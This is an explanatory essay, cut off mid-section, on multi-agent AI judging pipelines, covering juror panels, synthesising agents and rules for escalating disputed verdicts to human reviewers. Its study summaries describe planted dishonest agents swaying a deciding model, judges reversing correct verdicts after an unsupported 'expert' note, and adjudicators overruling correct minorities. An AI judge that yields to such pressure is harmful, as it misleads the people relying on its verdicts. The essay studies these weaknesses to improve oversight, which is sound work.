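# When to hand a disputed AI verdict to a person: synthesising agents and human escalation in multi-agent judging

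## What a multi-agent verdict pipeline is and where a person enters

A multi-agent verdict pipeline is an automated system that decides a case by asking several AI models for a verdict and combining their answers. The case may be a social-media post that someone wants taken down, a payment that looks fraudulent, or two chatbot answers that must be ranked. The models are usually large language models, programs that read and write text and can apply a written rulebook. Each model that gives its own verdict is a juror, and the jurors on a case form a panel. Another model, the synthesising agent (which researchers also call a meta-judge or an adjudicator), reads the jurors' verdicts and reasons and issues one combined verdict. Many cases end there, but others go to a person, the reviewer, and the people who build and study these systems disagree about which cases those should be.

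### One post and three jurors

In an invented case, a woman posts a screenshot of an abusive message from a stranger. The message contains an ethnic slur, spelled out, and her caption is "This is what I get every morning." Another user reports the post as hate speech. The platform bans slurs but lets people quote one to condemn it.

The pipeline sends the post and the rules to three jurors. One returns *remove* because the slur appears in full and the caption never explicitly condemns it. The other two return *keep* on the grounds that a person who displays abuse she has received is not endorsing it.

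The three jurors can be copies of the same model. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, built a moderation panel from five copies of one model, each with a prompt that stressed a different concern (harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law). Those copies judged separately. In other designs, jurors read each other's reasons and vote again, which changes the information available to later steps. Suppose the juror that voted *remove* reads the other two explanations and switches, making the recorded vote unanimous. The explanations may have pointed to something real in the caption, or the juror may have just followed the majority, but the final tally is the same in both cases. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes simple control programs that manage such discussions. They check what share of the jurors agree, or whether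 the last round changed anything, and then stop, continue or escalate.

If the jurors judged separately, the synthesising agent receives the post, the three jurors' split verdicts and their reasons. It can pick the strongest verdict or write a new one that draws on all three. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier experiments. Simpler pipelines count votes or average scores instead. For the screenshot, a vote count gives *keep*. A synthesising agent might agree, or might side with the lone juror's stricter reading of the rule.

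Either way, the pipeline now has an aggregate verdict, and a rule determines whether to release it or send the case to a reviewer. Sending it to a reviewer is called escalation. The rule might escalate every split, only the cases that the synthesising agent flags as uncertain, or every case of a certain kind. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a unanimous three-juror panel as high confidence, a two-to-one split as medium and three different answers as low. Someone still has to decide what to do with medium-confidence cases such as the screenshot. If a case is escalated, the reviewer reads the post and the rules, perhaps with the machine's verdict on the same screen, and decides. The pipeline's coverage is the share of cases it decides without a person.

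Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, ran nearly all of these steps on real material but left out the last one. They had 249 runs in which a coding agent had checked and submitted its own engineering program, and the program was wrong. Three juror models from three companies read each run separately and labelled what was wrong with the agent's checks, giving reasons and flagging uncertainty. In 104 cases the three sets of labels matched exactly, and the researchers kept them. The other 145, or 58%, went to a fourth model. The researchers gave it the jurors' labels and reasons under anonymous names, told it not to count votes, let it add a label that all three jurors had missed, and treated its answer as final. The high rate of disagreement partly reflects the task, since a run could carry several labels and a difference in any one of them counted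 as disagreement. People had read more than 20 of the runs to work out the categories, but no person settled the individual disputes.

A pipeline can also respond to a split by passing the case to a stronger model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one when the cheap judge is not confident enough.

### From one judge to a panel

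Human raters were slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics missed meaning because they compared answers with a reference text word by word. Researchers therefore began using a single strong model, typically GPT-4, to judge other models' output.

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) objected to using GPT-4 as the sole judge because it was costly and because model judges tend to favour their own output. In one chatbot ranking, GPT-4 placed another version of GPT-4 second, while human users' votes had placed it fourth. They replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), which scored each answer separately. They then combined the scores by vote for right-or-wrong questions and by averaging for graded ones.

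On three sets of factual questions, the panel's verdicts agreed with those of human annotators more closely than GPT-4's did. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement, is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 at seven to eight times the price.

Part of that gap came from the wording of the prompt. On the set where GPT-4 did worst, telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, most of the way to the panel's figure. On another set, Haiku alone slightly beat the panel that contained it. So the finding is fairly modest. A cheap mixed panel could do at least as well as one expensive judge, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. Still, panels soon became an ordinary software component. In the library *Verdict* (2025), a user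 lists the models for a jury, and the library pools their scores.

### Why more jurors should help

The mathematical case for panels dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* restates it in modern form. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of choosing correctly, that probability is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

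Take three independent jurors, each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the panel is right 89.6% of the time, and a panel of five such jurors would be right 94.2% of the time. When each juror is right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding jurors makes the majority less accurate. Three jurors that are each right 40% of the time reach the right majority verdict only 35.2% of the time.

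The same arithmetic applies to the screenshot. These three jurors all agree in 52% of cases, and when they do, they are right 98.5% of the time. In the other 48%, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one juror alone, because one *keep* and one *remove* cancel out, leaving the evidence of a single vote. Escalating every split would catch 12 of every 13 wrong majority verdicts, but it would also send nearly half of all cases to people.

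All of this assumes that the jurors are independent, which keeping them apart does not guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never communicate still share evidence, concepts and methods, any of which can mislead them together. Suppose all three jurors receive the screenshot through the same text-extraction program, and the program drops the caption. Each juror then sees only a slur, so all three return *remove*. The panel is unanimous and wrong, a result called false consensus. In the extreme case, where the three jurors always err together, the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single juror, at three times the cost. It also never splits, so a rule that escalates only split votes never sends its errors to a person. How close real panels come to this extreme has to be measured.

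The assumption about competence can also fail. A juror that is right on 80% of posts overall may be right on fewer than half of the posts that quote abuse, and on those posts a bigger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

### What a verdict can be right about

Condorcet's theorem assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Whether one exists depends on the question, and the screenshot raises at least three questions.

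Whether a stranger sent that message or the woman faked it is a question of fact, and somebody with access to the accounts could find out. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests its panels on questions of this kind. The jurors accept or reject pieces of database code, the pipeline accepts only what every juror accepts, and running the code shows whether the jurors were right.

If the question is whether most people, given the platform's rules, would call the post hate speech, a verdict is right when it matches the majority verdict of human raters. Much of the research on model judges works this way, and companies use a version of it. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the company compares its systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the systems.

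But raters often disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of pooling several ratings into a median and treating it as the truth, which they call the "ground-truth illusion". In one dataset they re-analysed, six people had rated 400 descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4. On nearly half of the descriptions, the ratings were at least two points apart. Such ratings always have a median, but a rater who departs from it is not necessarily wrong.

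People who agree on every fact about the post can still disagree about whether a platform should display slurs at all, even as testimony. This is a contested value judgement, and Wawer and Chudziak argue that a split panel on such a case may reflect competing values, although they grant that missing context or noise can produce the same split. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes the related point that ambiguity or principled disagreement among human raters can leave a case with several correct ratings. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings. Model judges also seem to match human ratings less closely on subjective questions. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the best single judge came within the range of human raters on task quality but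 stayed well outside it on two subjective criteria.

A reviewer's contribution depends on the target. To settle the factual question, the reviewer needs knowledge or evidence that the jurors lacked. If the target is the majority opinion of raters, one reviewer provides only a single opinion. On the value question, the reviewer may add authority more than accuracy, because someone has to answer for the platform's choice.

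### Where people use such pipelines

The oldest use is grading other models' output. According to You et al., the verdicts are used to compare models, provide reward signals in training, and filter machine-written training data.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would use language models for a "second opinion" on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta handed roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and plans to exceed 90% for some types of content. Neither account describes a full panel with a synthesising agent, but both concern the decision about what to leave to people.

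Fraud checks work in much the same way. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) covers scams and impersonation alongside harassment. Running a large model on every item is often too slow and expensive, so small models screen most items and large ones handle the ambiguous cases. People then review flagged items and hear appeals, so a person can also enter after the pipeline has released its verdict.

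Scientific peer review has long had this structure. Several referees report on a paper, usually without conferring, and an editor reads the reports and decides. A pipeline would replace some or all of the referees with models, and perhaps the editor too.

The most cautious arrangement is the code review product introduced in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). A team of agents searches each proposed change for bugs, but approval is "still a human call", so the product's coverage, meaning the share of changes approved without a person, is zero. The team is not strictly a panel, because each agent looks for a different class of fault, as Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation explains. A further step then checks the findings and discards false alarms.

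### Four views and three questions

There are four competing views between that zero and the full coverage of Hamdi's pipeline. The first is that very few cases should reach a person, because a capable synthesising agent can weigh the jurors' reasons and settle the dispute itself. The second is that a case should go to a reviewer when the jurors disagree, as they did over the screenshot. The third, more statistical, is that a case should go to a person when the expected cost of error, measured on past cases with known human verdicts, exceeds the cost of a review. The fourth is that people should decide some cases because the law or the stakes require it, even when every juror agrees.

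These views differ on three questions. Does agreement among jurors show that a verdict is right, given that models may err on the same cases? Do people judge the disputed cases better than the pipeline does? And do reviewers correct a machine's wrong verdicts or follow them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias?

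## The view that a synthesising agent should settle disputes itself

A vote count gives every verdict the same weight and ignores the reasons behind it. In the screenshot case, it returns *keep* whether or not the two jurors on that side considered the caption. A synthesising agent can read the jurors' reasons. If the lone juror has cited a clause of the rulebook that the other two missed, that reason should outweigh their weaker ones. The case for synthesis rests on the hope that a capable model can usually tell good reasons from weak ones.

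Letting a synthesising agent settle disputes would also save people's time. Jurors disagreed on 58% of the cases in the study by Hamdi and colleagues, and the three models in *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) disagreed on 39% of the questions. Sending all of those disputes to people would spare them only about half the work. A synthesising agent takes seconds and starts from the same written instructions every time, whereas two reviewers may read a rule differently. People would review only the cases in which the agent reports that neither side's reasons settle the matter.

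A synthesising agent that settles disputes could also improve accuracy. In the *Minority Sentinel* experiment, the outvoted juror had the right answer in about a quarter of the splits. An agent that always sided with the right juror would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. The difficulty is achieving much of that ten-point gain without losing accuracy on splits where the majority was right.

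### Weighing votes without reading the reasons

A pipeline may get some of that gain without a synthesising agent by keeping the vote and giving more weight to the better jurors.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, weight the models differently for each text. They started with ten models and a set of texts that people had already scored. For each model, they trained a small statistical program that uses measurable features of a text, such as its length, readability and topic, to predict how likely the model's score is to be close to the human one. For a new text, the pipeline picks the models with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. Suppose it picks three models that score a text 2, 4 and 4, with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The weights are then 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the text gets 2.8, where a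 plain average would give 3.3.

These juries agreed with human scores more closely than single judges or fixed juries did. On the two tasks where the researchers varied jury size, agreement was highest with about five to eight jurors and fell slightly with more, so the weaker jurors did some harm even with small weights.

That method needs human scores. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each rater's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. A program first treats the majority verdict on every case as correct and counts how often each juror disagrees with it, separately for posts that should stay and posts that should go. It then uses those error rates to recompute how likely each verdict is to be right, and recounts the errors against the revised verdicts. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

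Suppose the program finds that the lone juror in the screenshot case returns *remove* on 95% of posts that should go and on 5% of those that should stay. Each of the other two returns *remove* on 60% and 5%. The chance of seeing one *remove* and two *keeps* from these particular jurors is

0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the post should go, and

0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 if it should stay.

If the two kinds of post are equally common, the probability that the screenshot should be removed is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.045), or 77%, so the lone juror's verdict stands. The other two jurors each let 40% of bad posts through, so a *keep* from either is only weak evidence that a post should stay.

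The calculation assumes that, given the right answer, jurors err independently of one another. If the two lenient jurors tend to make the same mistakes, the program wrongly counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It also doesn't use the content of the post, so its result can't reflect the fact that the lenient jurors had a good argument in this case.

### Reading the reasons

A model can grade a verdict against set criteria. In *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the better answer in each of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions and explained each choice. Its picks were right 61.71% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and several other models then graded each pick from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, logical soundness and clarity. The pipeline computed a weighted total and kept only the picks that scored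 above 4.5.

The cut-off is less strict than it sounds because accuracy carries a weight of only 0.2. A pick that scores 3 out of 5 for accuracy and full marks elsewhere gets 4.6, which passes.

Filtering still helped. When the pipeline kept only the picks that both GPT-4o-mini and a Claude model put above the cut-off, which the researchers call majority voting, 77.26% of them were right. Averaging the two grades gave 75.56%. When the graders saw each other's assessments before settling on their own, accuracy fell to 72.58%. When a further agent summarised that discussion and issued the final grade, accuracy fell to 65.38%, less than four points better than no filtering. Li and colleagues suspect that the summarising agent had too much material to handle at once.

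All of these percentages cover only the picks that the pipeline kept. A pipeline can raise such a percentage by keeping fewer picks, but a person or a system still has to decide the cases it drops.

Pipelines that let jurors debate also need a rule for when to stop. A common rule ends the debate once the spread of verdicts stops changing from one round to the next, which avoids running rounds in which nothing happens. But verdicts may also stabilise because the jurors have given in to each other. Li and colleagues offer roughly this explanation for their own result, suggesting that opinions converged during discussion and that the lost variety had been useful on very hard problems. An earlier comparison by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), which He and colleagues cite, found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering separately when both used the same counting rule.

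Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tried to give the synthesising agent less to read. Their system, AgentAuditor, works as follows:

1. A program cuts each juror's reasoning into single steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
2. It lays the steps out as a tree. Where two jurors make nearly the same step, they share a branch, and where they part, the tree forks.
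3. At each fork, an auditor model gets the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each side. It picks the side with better support in the facts and logic.
4. The program follows that branch to the next fork, and so on until it reaches an answer.

In a word problem about pizza, the auditor rejected one branch that had mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another that had counted someone called Kate as a guest without any basis. Both errors are easy to miss in a full page of fluent reasoning.

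AgentAuditor beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average across four ways of organising the jurors and four sets of questions. An ordinary model judge that read all the reasoning did about as well as the vote. The two judges differed most on school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. The ordinary judge recovered the right answer on 6.7% of these, and AgentAuditor on 65.35%. On competition mathematics they were much closer, at 73% and 82%. AgentAuditor also used about 45% fewer tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge.

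Some of the advantage may come from training. Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on cases with known answers so that it would stop favouring the more popular branch. The advantage also shrank as the jurors improved. On the school mathematics problems, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest jurors and 0.4 to 0.7 with the strongest, which already got more than 92% right by voting. All the models in these tests were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

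The simplest way to save money is to call the synthesising agent only when the jurors disagree. Hamdi and colleagues did this with three models as jurors (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) and GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, as adjudicator. Astra received everything the jurors had, including the faulty program, a correct one and the test results, so it could judge the case afresh. Anthropic's commercial code review product uses a milder form of the same idea, in which the checking step determines only which findings the developer sees.

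### What happened when a model overruled the majority

The *Minority Sentinel* experiment is the most direct test of whether a synthesising agent settles disputes better than a vote does. Its three jurors were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each answered 1,754 questions on science, common sense, mathematics and similar subjects, first alone and then in two rounds of debate. All the questions had known answers.

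After the debate, the vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them. The researchers then compared several rules for deciding when to reverse the majority. Under one of them, GPT-4o acted as a typical synthesising agent, reading the whole debate and then deciding the answer.

Another was Minority Sentinel itself, a classifier made of many small decision trees, not a language model. Its inputs are 22 measurements of the debate, such as how often jurors changed sides, whether the minority held its position throughout, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. It uses these to estimate the probability that the minority is right, and reverses the majority only when that probability passes a threshold.

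| Rule for two-to-one splits | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and rules | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Simple regression on the 22 measurements | 24 | 12 | +0.68 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |

So the pipeline would have done better with no synthesising agent than with GPT-4o. He and colleagues blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the jurors. That may be part of the reason, but the results are also consistent with GPT-4o being too ready to overrule majorities. It reversed 164 of them, while the classifier intervened only 48 times. Of GPT-4o's reversals, 70 (43%) were right. Picking 164 splits at random would have produced about 42 correct reversals, so GPT-4o did learn something from the arguments. But reversals improve accuracy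 only if more than half of them are right.

The comparison also favours the classifier. The researchers chose its threshold separately for each set of questions, using the same questions they then scored it on. They acknowledge that this could inflate the result, especially on the science set, which had only 33 splits. With one threshold for all six sets, the gain drops from 1.71 points to 1.08. GPT-4o had no threshold to adjust. A judge that reported its confidence, and overruled the vote only when that confidence had proved reliable on past cases, might have scored higher than the vote.

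The classifier still relies partly on a language model, because eight of its 22 measurements are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning on each side. Without those eight, it made 32 right reversals and 7 wrong ones, so most of the benefit came from how the jurors behaved. On school mathematics, all 11 of its reversals were right, probably because the debate shows clear signs when a juror has found an arithmetic mistake. On common-sense questions, where the minority was right in 47% of splits, it made three right reversals and two wrong ones.

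Even the best rule in the table settles many disputes wrongly. Before any reversals, the majority was wrong in 25.5% of the splits. After Minority Sentinel's reversals, 21% of the splits still ended in the wrong answer, and after GPT-4o's reversals, 29% did.

The 84.3% ceiling is a separate limit. The majority was right on about 1,303 questions, and a perfect chooser would add the 175 on which the minority was right, making 1,478. No juror ended up with the right answer on the remaining 276, so no method that only chooses among the jurors' answers can get them right. He and colleagues count the majority as right in the other 511 splits, so the 276 must have been unanimous, and a pipeline that calls its adjudicator only on a split would never send those questions to the adjudicator. To beat the ceiling, an agent has to solve the problem itself, or the pipeline has to bring in somebody who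 can.

### Why a synthesising agent tends to follow the crowd

The argument for synthesis is that a synthesising agent weighs the judges' reasons instead of counting their votes. Several experiments suggest that the number of judges on each side affects how it weighs those reasons.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the final say on questions with known answers and let it read the opinions of five others. They secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. When all five were honest, the deciding agent did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models also coped with one or two dishonest agents. With three, their accuracy collapsed, and Gemma 3 12B's fell below 10% when all five argued for the wrong answer. A simple vote among the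 five would also fail at three, so having an agent weigh the reasons added little where it should have helped most.

Features of the arguments unrelated to their truth also mattered. A single dishonest opinion did more harm when it was three paragraphs long than when it was one sentence. For Qwen2.5 14B, the longer version lowered accuracy by about ten points on questions that contained enough information to answer them. Opinions written by more capable models were harder to resist. Appeals to expertise or logic swayed the 14B model further on academic questions but had little effect on the smaller Qwen2.5 model, which may have been too weak to follow them.

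The setting is harsher than ordinary judging, where honest jurors don't collude and five models would give the deciding agent the same wrong answer only if their mistakes had a common cause. Most of the deciding agents were also fairly weak by current standards, although Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

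Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, studied six designs in which models play medical specialists and pool their views on a case, with no agents planted to lie. They ran these designs on 14,400 cases in all, using text questions and medical images, and had another model flag failures at each step without interfering.

In 5.11% of cases, a correct minority view appeared but the synthesis or decision step kept the wrong majority answer. The denominator includes cases in which no specialist dissented, so correct dissenters were overruled at a higher rate than that. In one such case, the model playing the radiologist identified enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the synthesis adopted the reading of the two models that had called them normal.

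The rate was 3.75% in the first round of synthesis and between 17% and 19% in the second and third. These figures don't show whether repeated synthesis entrenches mistakes, because the cases that need a third round are probably the hard ones, and only some of the designs go that far.

A more common fault, found in 28.76% of cases, was accepting a claim because of the role assigned to the agent that made it. On one pelvic scan, two specialists stood by answer A, but the synthesising agent chose B because the agent labelled "Radiology" had chosen it. That label came from a prompt and did not reflect any training in radiology. Agreement could also hide conflicting reasoning. In one case, three specialists chose the same option by applying contradictory rules for staging cancer, and the synthesising agent treated the contradiction as a difference in terminology.

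These rates are rough. Medical experts checked 200 of the auditing model's flags and rejected 48. They also found six failures among 200 cases it had passed. Still, the individual cases show that the synthesising agent went wrong by working from the specialists' summaries without going back to the scan.

### Newer adjudicators, and what they do with evidence

Defenders of synthesis can fairly reply that many of these agents are old and that most only read what they are given. GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. A current adjudicator reasons far better, and it can check a juror's claims by running a program, querying a database or opening the original file. If the medical cases went wrong because no agent re-examined the scan, an agent that does re-examine it should avoid the problem.

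Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested that expectation in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). Their judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and had tools to inspect its work. Automatic checks determined the correct answer. Each judge assessed each piece of work three times on its own, then three more times with a note stating, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion to the judge's.

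Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, then failed the work anyway because the expert had. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the expert. These two models reversed slightly more often when they had investigated for more steps, though the correlation was weak, and it was negative for the two open-weight models.

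A synthesising agent reads other verdicts on every case, so it always faces this pressure. However, in a related test with Sonnet 4.6, the note had the least effect, though still a substantial one, when the researchers credited it to an earlier model judge, the kind of source a synthesising agent reads. Telling the judge to check for a particular fault also swayed it much less than telling it the fault was there. A pipeline might therefore do better to pass on the jurors' findings as points to check and leave out their verdicts, although Brown and colleagues did not test a panel.

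A one-line warning that told Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to any earlier review cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% of the verdicts that had been right. But it also cut helpful reversals, where the note corrected the judge, from 30% to 12% of the verdicts that had been wrong. On these figures, the warning is worthwhile only if the judge is right in more than about 58% of the cases where it and the note conflict. In the *Minority Sentinel* experiment, GPT-4o was right 43% of the time when it overruled the majority. The two settings differ a good deal, but an adjudicator with that record should probably defer to the jurors more often than it does.

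Evidence seems to help most when the agent can produce a decisive test. In the study by Brown and colleagues, judges changed their verdicts less on software repairs that came with tests they could run than on tasks where they had to inspect files. The study by Hamdi and colleagues includes a small trial of a similar arrangement with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, two of the strongest models of 2026. One agent wrote an engineering program. Another wrote tests from the specification, without seeing the first agent's source code, and only it could approve the result. The two models took turns in each role.

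The testing agent eventually approved a program in all 170 trials, and 16 of those programs (about 9%) were wrong. Writing alone in a single attempt, Fable got 13% wrong and Astra 18%. The comparison is loose because the pair could also run code and revise it, but having a checker with its own evidence probably explains some of the improvement. In one trial, Astra's tests exposed two separate errors that Fable's own checks had missed, and Fable fixed both. Two of the 17 tasks accounted for 15 of the 16 wrong programs. On one of those tasks, Astra approved a wrong program in all five trials where it tested Fable's code.

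This measures a strong agent as a tester, which is a different job from ruling on a dispute. GPT-6 Astra's work on the 145 cases that split the three jurors is the closest thing to a current test of that job, but Hamdi and colleagues did not compare its rulings with an engineer's. The jurors assigned an average of 1.75 fault labels per case, and the final labels average 1.94. Since the unanimous cases did not change, the whole increase comes from the disputed ones, where Astra assigned about a third of a label more per case than the average juror. It may have found real faults that some jurors missed, or it may have accepted too readily the labels of whichever juror reported the most.

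## The view that disagreement among jurors should trigger human review

On this view, an engineer should have ruled on the 145 cases that GPT-6 Astra settled in Hamdi and colleagues' study, because the jurors' disagreement had already identified them.

The first argument for this view is that comparing the jurors' verdicts takes very little extra computation, because the pipeline has already collected them. The rule also works from the first day of a new policy, when a platform has no past cases with known human verdicts but can still see where its jurors split. And a second model provides an outside check on the first, which may be confident in a wrong answer. The method in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) needs only two models and no labelled data. It measures how improbable one model's answer is according to the other, and flags very improbable answers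 as likely errors.

Defenders of the rule also expect jurors to split on the cases where a person can add the most. These include cases that are hard, cases that are ambiguous because the text or the rule allows two readings, and cases that are contested because people who agree on the facts want different outcomes.

Breast screening already applies such a rule to human judges. Two readers examine each mammogram, and a consensus meeting can decide the cases on which they differ. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reviewed two years of these meetings at one screening unit. Of 815 women whose readers disagreed, the meetings recalled 312 for further tests, which found 40 cancers, or about one for every 20 disputed cases. The other 503 women returned to routine screening.

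### Measuring a split

The simplest signal is the vote margin, the share of jurors behind the leading verdict minus the share behind the runner-up. The jurors split two to one on the screenshot, so the margin is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. A unanimous panel has a margin of 1. A rule might escalate every case with a margin below 0.5 to human review.

Vote entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread over the possible verdicts. For each verdict, multiply its share of the votes by the base-2 logarithm of that share, then add up the results and reverse the sign. For the screenshot, this gives

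−(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3) = 0.92

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two verdicts has an entropy of 1.

When *keep* and *remove* are the only options, margin and entropy rank cases in the same order. The rankings can differ once there is a third option, such as adding a warning label. If five jurors vote 3–2–0, the margin is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.97. If they vote 3–1–1, the margin is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.37. A margin rule would escalate the 3–2–0 post first, while an entropy rule would start with the 3–1–1 post.

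When jurors give scores instead of verdicts, the usual measure of their disagreement is the standard deviation. Suppose three jurors rate the harm in two posts from 0 to 10. Scores of 5, 5 and 6 for the first post have the same average as scores of 1, 5 and 10 for the second, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and 3.7. A pipeline that keeps only the average can't distinguish the two posts.

Votes from a small panel measure disagreement only coarsely. With three jurors and two verdicts, every case is either unanimous or two to one, so a platform with too few reviewers to check every split cannot tell from the votes which splits are worst. Five jurors add only one more level of disagreement.

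### Hard cases and unclear rules

There is good evidence that disagreement among jurors marks hard cases. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) tested the rule on systematic reviews, which involve sorting thousands of abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. Their pipeline accepts a verdict only when three models agree, and a person decides the rest. In the largest test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude agreed on 2,049 of 2,499 abstracts. Those verdicts matched the human ones 98% of the time, while a majority vote on all 2,499 matched 92%.

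That comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it is, because the 98% leaves out the hardest abstracts. But the two percentages also imply that the majority was wrong on about a third of the 450 disputed abstracts, which contained roughly four-fifths of all its errors. A person reading only those abstracts, 18% of the total, could therefore have corrected most of the mistakes.

The rule did less well on a set of 132 abstracts, where three older models agreed on only 57% and were right on 81% of those. Hilkenmeier and colleagues therefore have people screen 10–20% of the abstracts first, and abandon the method if the models do badly on that sample. Labelled data is needed to check whether unanimous verdicts are safe to release, though not to find the disagreements.

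Models also disagree more on texts that people read differently. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same texts and instructions to 13 models and three doctoral students. They measured disagreement among the models by Gini impurity, the chance that two models picked at random, with repeats allowed, give different labels. On the tasks where the students agreed most, it was 0.075 for texts on which all three students agreed and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed.

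This is a clear difference, but the models still agreed on many of the texts that divided people. The figures imply that a panel of three models drawn from the 13 would split on about 41% of those texts and on 12% of the others. So a small panel's splits are a useful sign of human disagreement, but a rule that relies on them would miss more than half of the texts that divide people.

A panel may also miss disputes that a platform would want to see if its jurors are models trained to reason towards a single checkable answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with similar ones that lacked this training. On the items that divided human raters most, the reasoning models gave the better estimate of how the raters had split in only 18% of comparisons. The study tested single models estimating human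 opinion, not panels.

Jurors sometimes disagree because the rule is unclear. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two small older ones did worse with the longer instructions. Having a reviewer decide the disputed posts one by one doesn't fix an unclear rule, so the next similar post will split the panel again.

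*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a better use of the reviewer's time. Six models sorted tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Two education experts then spent about three hours each labelling 120 remarks on which the models disagreed and explaining their choices. A model used those explanations to rewrite the rulebook for sorting remarks, and the models' accuracy on other remarks rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. With the experts' own final rulebook, which took months of work, accuracy was 57.8%. The experiment did not test having experts explain randomly chosen remarks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones.

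### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

A vote count doesn't show why the jurors disagree. Wawer and Chudziak tried to recover some of that information from the jurors' written reasons. They gave their five-juror moderation panel 1,000 items from a public collection of hate-speech ratings that includes each human rater's score. All five jurors were copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, and each wrote its reasons before choosing *keep* or *remove*.

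The method asks two things about each item:

1. Do the verdicts agree? The program takes the share of jurors behind the more popular verdict and counts 80% or more as agreement, which means at least four of the five.
2. Are the reasons similar? Another program turns each juror's explanation into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Five jurors make ten pairs. If the average over the ten is at least 0.72, the reasons count as similar.

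The two answers together give four states. The last column of the table shows the spread of the human raters' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

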